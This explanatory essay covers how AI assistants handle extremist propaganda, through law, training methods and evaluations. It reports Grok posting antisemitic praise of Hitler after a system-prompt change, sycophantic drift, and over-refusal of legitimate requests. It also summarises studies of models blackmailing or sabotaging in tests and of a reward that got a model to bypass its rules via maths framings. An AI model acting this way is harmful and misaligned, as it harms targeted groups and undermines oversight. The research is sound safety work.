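Under EU Regulation 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022, national authorities can order an online host to remove terrorist content within an hour. Such content includes material that glorifies terrorist acts in a way that creates a danger of more, and material that solicits people to join a terrorist group. Page five might qualify if the arsonist meant to intimidate the Velish as a population.

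Material published for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism doesn't count as terrorist content. The authorities have to assess the true purpose of publication, so the same six pages could be lawful in a university's archive and unlawful on the League's website.

In Britain, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, or to view it online. The Court of Appeal held in 2008 that the information must offer practical help, so a text that only encourages terrorism isn't enough. A parent who finds a manifesto containing no instructions probably hasn't committed this offence.

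Anyone charged under section 58 can argue that they had a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the Act has expressly listed journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses. It doesn't mention teaching or parents, but the list isn't exhaustive.

Section 2 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to pass on publications that encourage terrorism, including those that glorify it in a way that invites imitation. The person must intend to encourage terrorism or be reckless about doing so. Researchers have no special exemption, but people who didn't intend to encourage terrorism have a defence if the text neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement, and this was clear in all the circumstances.

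That defence is close to the copying test. A summary that attributes every claim to the League makes it fairly clear by itself that the writer doesn't endorse them. If a journalist posts a clean translation, the defence depends on what the journalist wrote around it.

Germany protects teaching and research more explicitly. Section 86 of the Criminal Code forbids spreading the propaganda of banned parties and associations, Nazi organisations and groups on the EU's terrorist list. It would cover the League's propaganda only if the League belonged to one of those categories. It exempts civic education, art, research, teaching and reporting on current or historical events. Section 130, on incitement to hatred, could apply even if Section 86 didn't, but the same exemption covers people who distribute hateful texts for those purposes.

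A 2007 German case shows how a court can separate use from mention. A lower court had fined a mail-order trader for displaying a banned symbol because he sold anti-Nazi goods with crossed-out swastikas on them. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the conviction because the goods obviously opposed Nazism, even to buyers who knew nothing about the trader's politics. An assistant's answer is safest when its disagreement with the League is equally obvious.

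New Zealand took stronger action against a single text in March 2019, when its Chief Censor, David Shanks, classified the Christchurch manifesto as objectionable. This made it illegal to possess or share. Knowingly possessing it can lead to up to ten years in prison, and distributing it to up to 14. Shanks said the manifesto differed from lawful hate speech because its author had designed it to inspire more murders. Researchers and reporters could apply for an exemption, so a historian in New Zealand needs permission before possessing the text, whereas a British historian relies on a legal defence if prosecuted. The censor's office accepted that quoting extracts in news reports might not break the law.

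Most of the developers discussed here are American, and US law permits much more. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US government has been able to punish people for advocating violence only if they mean to produce imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The Orrin League could probably publish its manifesto there. A refusal by an American company's model therefore usually reflects the company's own choice and doesn't mean the request was illegal.

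### Which laws reach an assistant's answer

Legislators wrote most of these laws with human publishers and readers in mind, so the laws don't fit an assistant's private answer well. The legal position is clearer once a user posts the answer.

| Law | Private answer | Answer that a user posts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2021/784 | Probably outside the law, which covers material available to the public | The host must remove terrorist content if ordered to |
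| UK, section 58 | The user could be liable for keeping practical instructions | Readers could also be liable |
| UK, section 2 | The company's liability is untested | The user could be liable |
| Germany, sections 86 and 130 | The company's liability is largely untested | The user could be liable, subject to the exemption |
| New Zealand's classification law | The user could be liable for saving a banned text | The user could be liable for distributing it |

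If anyone can open a shared link to a conversation, the AI company is arguably hosting the text for the public, and an authority might send the company a removal order.

When the assistant's own output encourages terrorism, it is harder to identify a person who is legally responsible. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, argued in *The Telegraph* in January 2024 that only humans can commit terrorism offences. Section 2 covers providing a service that lets others read a terrorist publication, but prosecutors would still have to prove that someone intended to encourage terrorism or was reckless about doing so. A company that had ignored repeated warnings about its model would be easier to prosecute than one whose filter had failed once.

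A chatbot's public replies are easier to pursue legally than its private ones. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in France. In November 2025, after Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, Paris prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation of X. This shows that prosecutors are willing to treat a chatbot's posts as a possible offence, though an investigation doesn't establish who is liable.

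Regulators can also act without proving a crime. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including terrorist material. In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, confirmed that this includes AI-generated content users share with each other. A chatbot that talks to only one user at a time could fall outside those duties. In February 2026 the government announced it would close this gap.

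If the law requires a model to leave something out, the model should tell the user. When local law requires more to be removed than OpenAI's own rules do, OpenAI tells its models to state what kind of information they have removed and why. If a user in New Zealand pastes in the Christchurch manifesto and asks for a translation, a model that follows this instruction has to explain that the law prevents it from giving the full text, and can't just return a shorter version.

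### A rule for the Orrin League

A developer could combine a few firm limits with a reason that helps the model apply them:

> Help people understand the Orrin League's propaganda. Report what the League claims, wants and justifies, and make clear throughout that the claims are the League's. Correct the claim that the Velish caused the housing shortage, unless the user asks for no commentary. Quote only as much as necessary. You may translate, shorten or classify text the user pastes in, but label any translation or summary as the League's material and don't make it more persuasive than the original. Don't write new material that recruits for the League or campaigns to take homes or rights from the Velish, whatever reason the user gives. Don't help with anything the user plans to use to promote the League. People often share an answer without the question, so the answer alone should make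 clear that it is about the League and not from it.

In the first hard case, a user of an ordinary chat app pastes in all six pages and types, "Translate this into Spanish. Just the text, no notes." Under the rule, the assistant translates everything and puts one identifying line at the top of each page, even though the user didn't want it.

Refusing would mostly inconvenience people with good reasons to read the text, because free translation programs would produce the same text without a label. Some developers would still rather refuse, because the League could gain Spanish-speaking readers. This result is the least certain of the three. The answer should be different for the Christchurch manifesto, which later killers have named as an influence and which some users can't legally possess.

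The second request comes from a Velish tenants' association, whose members want the five nastiest lines from the manifesto for a poster headed "This is what they say about us". They are the League's targets, and they intend the poster as counter-speech. But it would put the League's words on walls across the region, where some people will read only the large print. Phillips warned about lists of this kind.

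The rule tells the assistant to quote only what the point needs, and one line is probably enough:

> The League praised the man who set fire to our neighbours' home. Read page 5 of its manifesto.

This contains no quotations and is arguably worse for the League than quoting its slogans would be. If the association still wants all five lines, the assistant should provide them from the text it has been given, each with a reply in the same sentence. The association is entitled to decide how to answer people who want its members out of their homes. Such a poster makes its opposition obvious, as the crossed-out swastikas do.

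For the third request, suppose the League has won an election and turned page five into law. A housing official asks for a leaflet that tells Velish tenants what the law requires of them. The tenants urgently need to know the deadlines and whether they can appeal, so refusing to explain the law would hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. But the official might also want the leaflet to describe the evictions as "returning homes to local families".

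The assistant can explain the law but should leave that phrase out. The rule works here because it depends on what the League wants to do to the Velish, which an election doesn't change. The new law also wouldn't oblige OpenAI's models to help the government enforce it, because OpenAI's commitment to follow local law is subject to its red-line principles, under which nobody should use its models for persecution.

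If the official returns to ask for 300 eviction letters, the propaganda rule doesn't clearly forbid writing them, because the letters wouldn't recruit anyone or argue for anything. The developer needs a separate rule against taking part in discrimination.

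## Training a model to analyse without promoting

A written rule, such as the one for the Orrin League, has no effect on a model until a developer trains the model to follow it. The older method was to train the model to answer some requests and refuse others. That works reasonably well when the request itself shows the harm, as when someone asks how to build a bomb.

With propaganda, both groups would contain the same document. If a moderator and a recruiter both paste in the League's manifesto, their requests share a topic and most of their words. A model that has learned to respond to topic and wording will refuse both requests or help with both. The labels also don't distinguish an attributed summary from one that reads like a leaflet. Both count as complying, so this training doesn't train the model to produce the first rather than the second.

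Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the same weakness in o3, an OpenAI model with refusal training. They asked it for the current, battery and wiring needed to set off a pyrogen (a material common in fireworks) from a distance. o3 gave all the figures when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question began "Tell me how to".

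### Rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, annotators compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The result depends heavily on the annotators' instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which didn't help users in other countries. Annotators with no guidance on propaganda might likewise prefer whichever summary sounds most disapproving.

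Mu and colleagues instead broke a policy into short statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as that it criticises the user's morals. A grader model estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the estimates feed into the reward. In simplified form:

> total reward = helpfulness score + (the sum, over all statements, of weight × probability that the statement is true)

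For the League, the statement "names the League as the source of each claim" could have a positive weight and "criticises the user for asking" a negative one. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, this method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for human feedback. The two were about equally safe, so the gain came largely from fewer needless refusals. The choice of grader matters a lot, since the smallest judged only 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%.

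Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a policy before answering. The developer first puts the policy in the prompt, and the model reasons through it and answers. A judge model filters out the unsafe answers. The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the remaining answers and their reasoning, so that it learns to recall the relevant rule without being shown it. This should help with the League, because a model can work out that a moderator's request falls under an exception. But the model still had to choose between complying and refusing, and o3 failed the fireworks test despite having this training.

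### Safe-completion training, step by step

Yuan and colleagues kept the first stage of deliberative alignment but changed the responses the model can choose from. It can answer a harmless request in full, give a limited answer where the policy restricts the content, or refuse, giving a reason and suggesting alternatives.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, and two reward models each give the answer a score from 0 to 1. The safety score, *s*, is 1 if the answer fully complies with the policy, 0 if it seriously breaks it, and somewhere in between for a minor or borderline breach. The helpfulness score, *h*, is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer serves the user's goals indirectly, through a well-explained refusal or a useful alternative. The reward for the answer to prompt *i* is the product:

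> rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here are the three summaries of the manifesto from the section on composing answers, with invented scores:

| Answer to "Summarise this" | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged summary | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Uncritical summary | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Good summary | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

An answer has to do well on both scores, so neither a vague answer nor a leaflet written for the League can score highly overall. If the teacher asks for a League leaflet, writing one should score close to 0, while explaining how such leaflets work might score 0.7 for indirect help.

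But the ranking depends on the policy behind *s*. The uncritical summary scores only 0.1 because the grader treats the missing attribution and the admiring line about the arsonist as serious breaches. If the policy mentioned neither, *s* might be 0.6 and the reward 0.48, more than twice that of the hedged summary. Training would then push a model that struggles to write the good summary towards the uncritical one.

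Another reason a developer can't simply copy the recipe is that OpenAI designed it mainly for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where more detailed answers are more dangerous and a general overview is usually safe. With propaganda, the general overview is the hedged summary, which the parent learned nothing from, and the good summary is the most detailed of the three. The danger of a summary of the manifesto depends mostly on whose voice it is in, so a grader that penalises detail will train the model to be vague.

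### What the results cover

Yuan and colleagues first compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. More than half of these were about illicit activity, and the rest included hate speech. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, its answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Part of this difference comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark.

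They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the first comparison is better evidence for the method.

Human reviewers agreed with the automated graders. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for a comparable refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The safe-completion model's mistakes were also milder, with a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe.

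These results make it fairly likely that the method would help with the League, but none of the prompt categories was extremist propaganda, and the researchers don't report separate results for summaries or translations. Safety on malicious hate prompts improved in the first comparison, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster GPT-5 model, which also had the new training, did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech.

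OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to users flagged as potentially high-risk. This could help against a known recruiter, but an automated system could also flag a moderator who pastes in violent manifestos all day, and Astra would then apply the stricter boundary to the moderator's requests.

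*ALTSTEER (2026)* takes a more conservative approach. It steers the model towards explaining its refusals and offering a constructive alternative, without changing which requests it refuses. This would help the teacher who wanted a leaflet, but the parent whose request the model wrongly refused would still have no summary.

### Training from a constitution

Anthropic relies more on a constitution, a general account of how its models should think. It has Claude use the constitution to write conversations where the constitution might matter, write answers that fit it, and rank possible answers. Anthropic can use all of this material to train later models.

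Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested what such training data needs to include. They placed models in fictional situations where blackmail, sabotage or framing someone would serve the model's goals. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant that didn't do these things lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well, although they were very different from the test situations.

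To make that smaller set, Claude rewrote each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its context. Without this step the rate was 19%. A developer could do the same for summaries of propaganda by having a model draft a summary, reread the rule on attribution and rewrite the draft.

Those experiments didn't test summaries of manifestos, so the numbers may not apply here. The explanations were also part of the answers users would see, and a moderator sorting 4,000 posts doesn't want ethical reasoning with every label. For this behaviour, the reasons probably belong in a different kind of training text. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one test. A document could explain why attribution matters without teaching the model to repeat the explanation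 whenever a user asks for a summary.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining (2026)* starts even earlier, applying a constitution to the text from which a model first learns language. Under one clause, dehumanising language violates human dignity. Anyone labelling text under that clause would need to distinguish a leaflet that calls people vermin from a history book that quotes it, or the model would learn to treat the history book as suspect.

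A badly designed reward can also override what a model learned from a constitution. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small open model on a constitution with a rule against helping people cause serious harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through the reward training, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the same model without the constitution, but by the end the two rates were about equal. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the constitution-trained model reasoned that its rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other model.

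This reward was deliberately perverse, and a larger model might resist it longer, but a developer could create a milder version by accident. If the helpfulness grader gives higher scores to smooth summaries that omit attributions such as "the League claims", the model may learn to write them and to reason that its rule covers recruitment, not summaries.

### Data sets against over-refusal

Teaching a model what to refuse tends to make it refuse too much, so researchers have built data sets of harmless requests that look harmful. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 16,000 of them across 44 categories. One model writes a request that is meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, and another judges whether it is harmless. The request is kept only if at least one of several test models refuses it and a final check confirms that it is harmless. Feedback from each round helps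 the first model write a more misleading request. People then checked the 1,100 requests in the test set.

After 1,300 of the training examples were added to 12,000 ordinary ones, Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model, gave useful answers to 99% of harmless test requests, up from 57%, with no loss of safety. On another group's test, the rise was from 45% to 65%. This smaller gain is a better guide to how the training would work on requests from elsewhere.

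The answers in the data set follow a fixed structure that is less suitable for propaganda. Each one points out the safe and unsafe interpretations of the request, answers the safe one, discusses the risks of the other and ends with a reminder to be careful. A parent who asked what the manifesto says would have to read about the unsafe interpretation first. Zhang and colleagues also count partial answers as useful if they engage constructively with the request, so a model could score well while leaving out page five. The method for finding wrongly refused requests is worth reusing, but the answers need rewriting.

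### The training data this behaviour needs

The most useful examples would be matched pairs, in which the document stays the same and only the purpose or the form of the output changes. The model then can't get the answer right by reacting to the word "Velish". Some pairs should differ only in ways that don't affect the right answer, because a model that has seen only pairs where the difference matters will start to treat every difference as important.

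| First request | Second request | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise this for a news story. | Summarise this as a handout for our stall. | Write an attributed summary for the first user, and decline the second. |
| Which sentence breaks the rule on praising violence? | Reword that sentence so it no longer breaks the rule. | Give the first user a label and a reason. Don't help the second evade the rule. |
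| Explain how this leaflet persuades people. | Write a leaflet that persuades people the same way. | Both users get an explanation, and neither gets a new leaflet. |
| Summarise this. | I'm a professor. Summarise this. | Give the same answer. |

The wording of the requests has to vary too. If "leaflet" appears only in requests the model should decline, the model will learn to decline anyone who mentions a leaflet, including a teacher who wants one explained. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to their training conversations improved behaviour in unrelated tests. So some of the pairs should use a moderation company's system prompt, and others should include pages from a web search.

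Training should include examples with long documents, because attribution becomes less reliable as an answer gets longer. A model that writes five good sentences about a manifesto may misattribute statements when it summarises a 300-page court file, especially if the propaganda begins on page 210. The grader must read the whole answer, because a check of the opening paragraph would miss this mistake.

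The training data should cover many languages and many kinds of extremist movement. In an experiment described earlier, unverifiable claims of authority increased refusals much more in French than in German, so behaviour learned in one language doesn't reliably appear in another. A model trained only on neo-Nazi texts may learn to equate extremism with neo-Nazism, and miss a movement whose text discusses housing for two pages before introducing its extremist ideas.

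Subject experts should write some of the answers. A historian can see that a phrase comes from an older pamphlet, and a translator can tell when "the guests" is an insult. Members of the targeted group may notice a slur that both would miss. Experts are expensive, but a developer doesn't need them to write everything. Mu and colleagues tuned their graders on only 518 hand-labelled answers, so a few weeks of experts' time might be best spent on the criteria and on hard cases. Where experts disagree, for example about how much of the propaganda to quote, the developer should record each view rather than average them, because the model may need to offer both versions.

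Training a grader also requires examples of bad answers, which in this case means propaganda leaflets. Mu and colleagues used a model without safety training to write the rule-breaking answers for their data. A developer who did this for propaganda would end up with a large file of recruitment material, so they should use an imaginary movement where possible and restrict access to any material about real ones.

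### Mistakes that training can introduce

Adding a disclaimer is often the easiest way to raise a safety score. Suppose the reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety, and an answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, giving 0.72. If an opening warning raises safety to 0.9 and lowers helpfulness by only 0.05, the reward rises to about 0.77, and the model learns to warn everyone. The warning doesn't make the summary any safer to copy. A developer can add a statement to the grader's list that penalises uninformative warnings. In a similar example from OpenAI, unrelated to extremism, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the rejected answer starts with ethical questions for the user to consider.

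Agreement that grows over a long conversation is harder to catch, because a grader that scores one reply at a time could pass every reply. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can make a model agreeable. Each reply may concede only slightly more than the last, but by the twentieth, the assistant may be discussing "the Velish problem" as though it had raised the subject itself.

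OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too sycophantic. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. Those figures are for ordinary conversations. For the League, the developer would also want long training conversations in which the grader compares the last reply with the first. The grader shouldn't reward disagreement as such, or the model will start disputing the League's correct rent figures.

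A model may also treat ideologies unevenly, correcting every claim from one side but leaving similar claims from the other uncorrected. The developer can test for this with more matched pairs, such as the League's manifesto and one in which a Velish group blames the majority in the same words. The model should apply the same standard of evidence to both, though it needn't reach the same conclusion. If one group praises arson and the other only complains, an even-handed summary will make the first look worse.

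Filters outside the model are a separate problem, because training the model better can't fix them. The model may write an excellent summary of page five that a filter then blocks for mentioning a burning hostel. A developer who tests only the model will record a success even though the user sees a refusal. It would help to train the filter on the same matched pairs, and to have it judge the finished answer instead of the pasted document. The developer also needs to log which component blocked the answer, since otherwise someone may spend months retraining the model when the filter caused the refusal.

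### Grok in July 2025

A few lines in a system prompt can override much of what a model has learned. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length xAI's detailed account of one such case. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that feeds instructions to the version of Grok that replies to people on X, and mistakenly brought back old instructions. Over the next 16 hours, before xAI switched it off, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler".

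xAI ran experiments to find out which of the instructions were responsible, and named three. Two were the ones mentioned in the previous section, about not being afraid to offend and reflecting a post's tone. The third told Grok to reply like a human, keep things engaging and not repeat what the post had already said.

xAI said these instructions made Grok prioritise being engaging over its core values. When a thread contained hateful posts, the instruction to match the thread's tone led Grok to go along with them instead of answering responsibly or refusing. This is the growing agreement described above, except that Grok agreed publicly with a whole thread.

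xAI deleted the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It didn't reverse everything, however. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they had empirical support, and told Grok to assume that the media are biased.

The old code may not have been the whole cause. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had already added similar lines about political incorrectness and media bias to Grok's public prompt that week. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that after the episode, people noticed xAI had deleted a recently added line from that prompt, though xAI blamed a different change. The Decoder describes tests by *The New York Times* in which Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions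 by 11 July, though not on most social issues. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

The episode caused a further problem a week later. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the new Grok 4 had no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and repeated it. Coverage of Grok's propaganda had become a source for Grok, much as news reports can lead readers to an extremist phrase. xAI adjusted the prompts again.

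xAI stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. That is true of the code, but a model that starts praising Hitler because its instructions tell it to match the tone of a thread also has a gap in its training. OpenAI considers system prompts a weaker influence on a model than training, and Grok shows that even a weaker influence can be enough. A developer could therefore add the same kind of instruction to the matched pairs. The system prompt tells the assistant to match the user's tone, and the user is first a football fan and then a League supporter celebrating the fire. With the fan, the model should join in. With the supporter, it can keep the reply short and informal, but it should still say that people were living in the hostel.

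## Measuring whether a model gets the balance right

A developer who has trained a model on such pairs still needs to test whether it learned the intended behaviour. If a test counts only harmful answers or only unhelpful ones, a model's score can improve while its answers get worse. Most published results on extremism count only harmful answers.

### The ADL AI Index

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published its AI Index in January 2026. Between August and October 2025, it held more than 25,000 conversations with six models on 37 topics, in three categories it calls anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist. The conversations took five forms: survey questions, open-ended prompts, multi-step conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. Both people and AI models assessed the replies.

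JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem* reports that Claude came first with 80 points out of 100, followed by ChatGPT (57), DeepSeek (50), Gemini (49), Llama (31) and Grok (21). Each model had 4,181 conversations, according to Digitpatrox's *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL*. If those conversations were independent, chance could move an overall score by at most about 1.5 points either way. DeepSeek's one-point lead over Gemini could therefore be due to chance, but Claude's 23-point lead over ChatGPT is much too large for chance to explain.

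The scores are for models from 2025. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford’* lists Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 among the versions tested, and their developers have since released successors to all three.

Models did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries. Among the subject categories, they did worst on extremist material. Claude had the highest score in that category, 62, but it scored 90 in the anti-Jewish category. Daniel Kelley, who directs ADL's technology centre, told JNS that AI companies tend to focus on catastrophic harms, such as help with bombs and chemical weapons. He wants them to train models on the characteristics of different extremist movements.

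Grok's results show how much the form of a question matters. Grok got perfect or nearly perfect marks when ADL asked whether it agreed with anti-Jewish or anti-Zionist statements. But it scored zero on five of the 15 tests, which covered five forms of question in each of three categories. ADL's earlier study, *Generating Hate*, asked only about agreement, questioning each of four models 8,600 times. A test like that would have made Grok look safe. It would also have missed how people usually use an assistant, since many ask for a summary of a manifesto and few ask whether it agrees with one.

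### What ADL's scoring rewards

Outside the survey questions, ADL gave its highest scores to models that told the user a prompt was harmful and explained why. In one test Kelley described, researchers gave the models an article denying the Holocaust, then asked them to summarise it and write talking points supporting it. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why, and lower if it complied.

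That scoring makes sense for the talking points, which would be new propaganda, but less sense for the summary. The best reply to both requests would summarise the article, attribute and correct its claims, and decline to write the talking points. A model that refused everything and gave a good reason might do just as well under ADL's scoring, even though a historian would learn nothing about the article from its reply.

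This also affects how to interpret the poor results on document summaries. A low score might mean that a model summarises propaganda uncritically, which would be bad for the parent, or that it writes talking points when asked to, which is a different failure. ADL's own examples include models that gave arguments for the theory that Jews control the financial system, with no counterarguments and no indication that the theory is harmful. Those are failures either way, but they don't show how often a model gets an ordinary summary wrong. A developer would need separate scores for the two requests to know what to fix.

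Similarly, DeepSeek refused to write talking points for Holocaust denial but wrote some affirming that Jewish financial networks had played an underappreciated role in American finance. The milder wording probably helped the second request get past the model's training. The League might put such a claim on page two of a manifesto, before anything that looks extreme, so a test without claims like this would miss a good deal of propaganda.

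### The objection to the "anti-Zionist" category

ADL treats some hostility to Zionism as a form of antisemitism. Other Jewish groups and some of ADL's own staff have criticised its positions on this. The disagreement matters for a score because the category includes both the statement that "Zionists helped plan 9/11" and the statement that the United Nations had no right to create Israel out of Palestine.

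The claim about 9/11 is an old conspiracy theory with "Zionists" in place of "Jews". People disguise antisemitism this way, and a test that left such claims out would reward models for missing the disguise. The claim about the United Nations is an argument about law and history. It is open to serious objections, but someone can make it without wanting to harm anyone or take away their rights, so it isn't extremist propaganda as defined at the start. A good assistant would explain the dispute, including the strongest objections to the claim.

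Under ADL's scoring, a model that explained the dispute without calling the claim harmful could lose points for a good answer. The category's score doesn't show whether that happened, because it combines both sorts of statement. ADL could publish a separate score for each, so that people who disagree about Zionism could use the scores they accept.

The objection doesn't change the top and bottom of the ranking, since Claude also led on extremist material and Grok scored below 35 in all three categories. Models in the middle could well change places if ADL dropped the disputed statements.

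### When a user asks for both sides

Another of ADL's prompts asks for the strongest evidence for and against a claim, "with both sides presented equally persuasively". Students preparing for a debate often ask for this. Whether complying should count as a failure depends on the claim.

For a question of values, such as whether people who have waited longest should get the next free home, two equally strong cases may be exactly what the user needs. For a false claim of fact, the instruction asks for something that can't be done honestly. Suppose a user asks for equally persuasive evidence for and against the claim that the Velish caused the housing shortage. An honest assistant would have to disobey part of the request:

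> The League's best evidence is that rents and waiting lists have grown, which is true. But none of its figures are about the Velish, who rent one home in fifty. I can't make the two sides equally persuasive without inventing evidence.

A model that discusses both sides of a claim should state the weakness of the evidence next to the evidence, so that each half of the answer can stand alone. Otherwise, a user could copy only the half that supports the claim and use it as a leaflet. The leaflet could persuade people even if every statement in it were accurate, since experiments by Costello and colleagues found that accurate arguments for a conspiracy theory still raised belief in it a little. This risk is the best argument for marking down two-sided answers, but it doesn't justify failing every model that gives one.

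A fairer scoring rule would have graders check whether the model invented or exaggerated anything, whether it made clear how strong the evidence is, and whether the supporting half of the reply would work as propaganda by itself. The reply above passes all three checks, though it never describes the user's question as harmful.

### No failures in a hundred conversations

Developers also publish their own results. Anthropic reports that in automated conversations about violent extremism, each up to 15 turns long, Claude Opus 4.5 had no failures, while its predecessor, Opus 4.1, failed 13%, plus or minus 7 percentage points. This is a large improvement, but Opus 4.5 could still fail in other conversations.

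Suppose a model's true failure rate is *p*, and someone tests it in 100 independent conversations. The chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 100 times. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result, set that chance to 5%:

> (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.03

A model that fails 3% of the time would still get a perfect score in about one out of twenty tests of 100 conversations each. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of conversations gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

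If the 7 points in the Opus 4.1 figure are a 95% margin of error, the usual formula implies that Anthropic ran roughly 90 conversations. For that many conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.3% for Opus 4.5. The range for Opus 4.1 starts at 6%, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

All this assumes that the conversations were independent, but a developer can easily break that assumption by running the same script many times. If 100 conversations came from ten scripts, and the model always treated a given script the same way, there would be only ten independent results. A perfect score on ten allows a true failure rate of up to 26%. Anyone who publishes such a figure should therefore state the number of different situations as well as the number of conversations.

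Anthropic summarises its results for later models more broadly. It found that Opus 5 handled multi-turn conversations about as well as Opus 4.8 and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of its recent models, but that its answers were sometimes longer and more detailed than was desirable for reducing harm. It also reported that Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5. These summaries combine many subjects, so a model could get better at discussing weapons and worse at discussing propaganda without changing the overall result.

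In both cases, the models handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. A business that builds a product on the same model may not get that benefit unless it writes similar instructions.

### A gap of two prompts

OpenAI gives separate scores for extremism. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August versions of two models, the scores are the share of answers that did not break the company's policy:

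| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, text only | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Extremism, text with images | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.930 |

In the top row, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 94% safe and Sol 91%, a difference that OpenAI found was not statistically significant. A small number of prompts may explain this. The smallest set that could produce all three scores in the row is 53 prompts, with 50, 48 and 49 safe answers. Multiples of 53 and some larger numbers would also fit, but if there were 53 prompts, the two models differed by only two safe answers.

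GPT-5.5 Instant failed three of the 53 prompts and Sol failed five. If the two models were equally safe and made eight mistakes between them, a gap of two or more would occur about 72% of the time. Sol would have had to fail 11 prompts, lowering its score to 0.79, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. A test this small can detect a very large drop in safety but would miss most changes that a developer might care about.

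A difference that isn't significant offers limited reassurance, because the models may still differ even though the test couldn't tell them apart. Both August models scored below GPT-5.5 Instant on both tests. OpenAI describes Luna's lower score on images as a minor regression with low statistical significance. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Sol scores lower on extremism than its GPT-5.6 counterpart, but again the difference isn't significant. GPT-6 Astra does as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better on every safety evaluation. Several small falls in the same direction are weak evidence of a real decline, because related models tend to make the same mistakes on the same prompts. They would justify writing a few hundred more prompts, which costs little compared with training a model.

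### Hard prompts and ordinary conversations

OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models were getting wrong, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A score of 0.906 therefore doesn't mean that the model gives unsafe answers to 9% of questions about extremism.

OpenAI has developed a method called deployment simulation to estimate what happens in ordinary use. It takes past conversations from users who allow this, removes the final answer, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then labels the new answers. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this method to estimate that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would break OpenAI's harassment policy, or about 86,000 in a billion.

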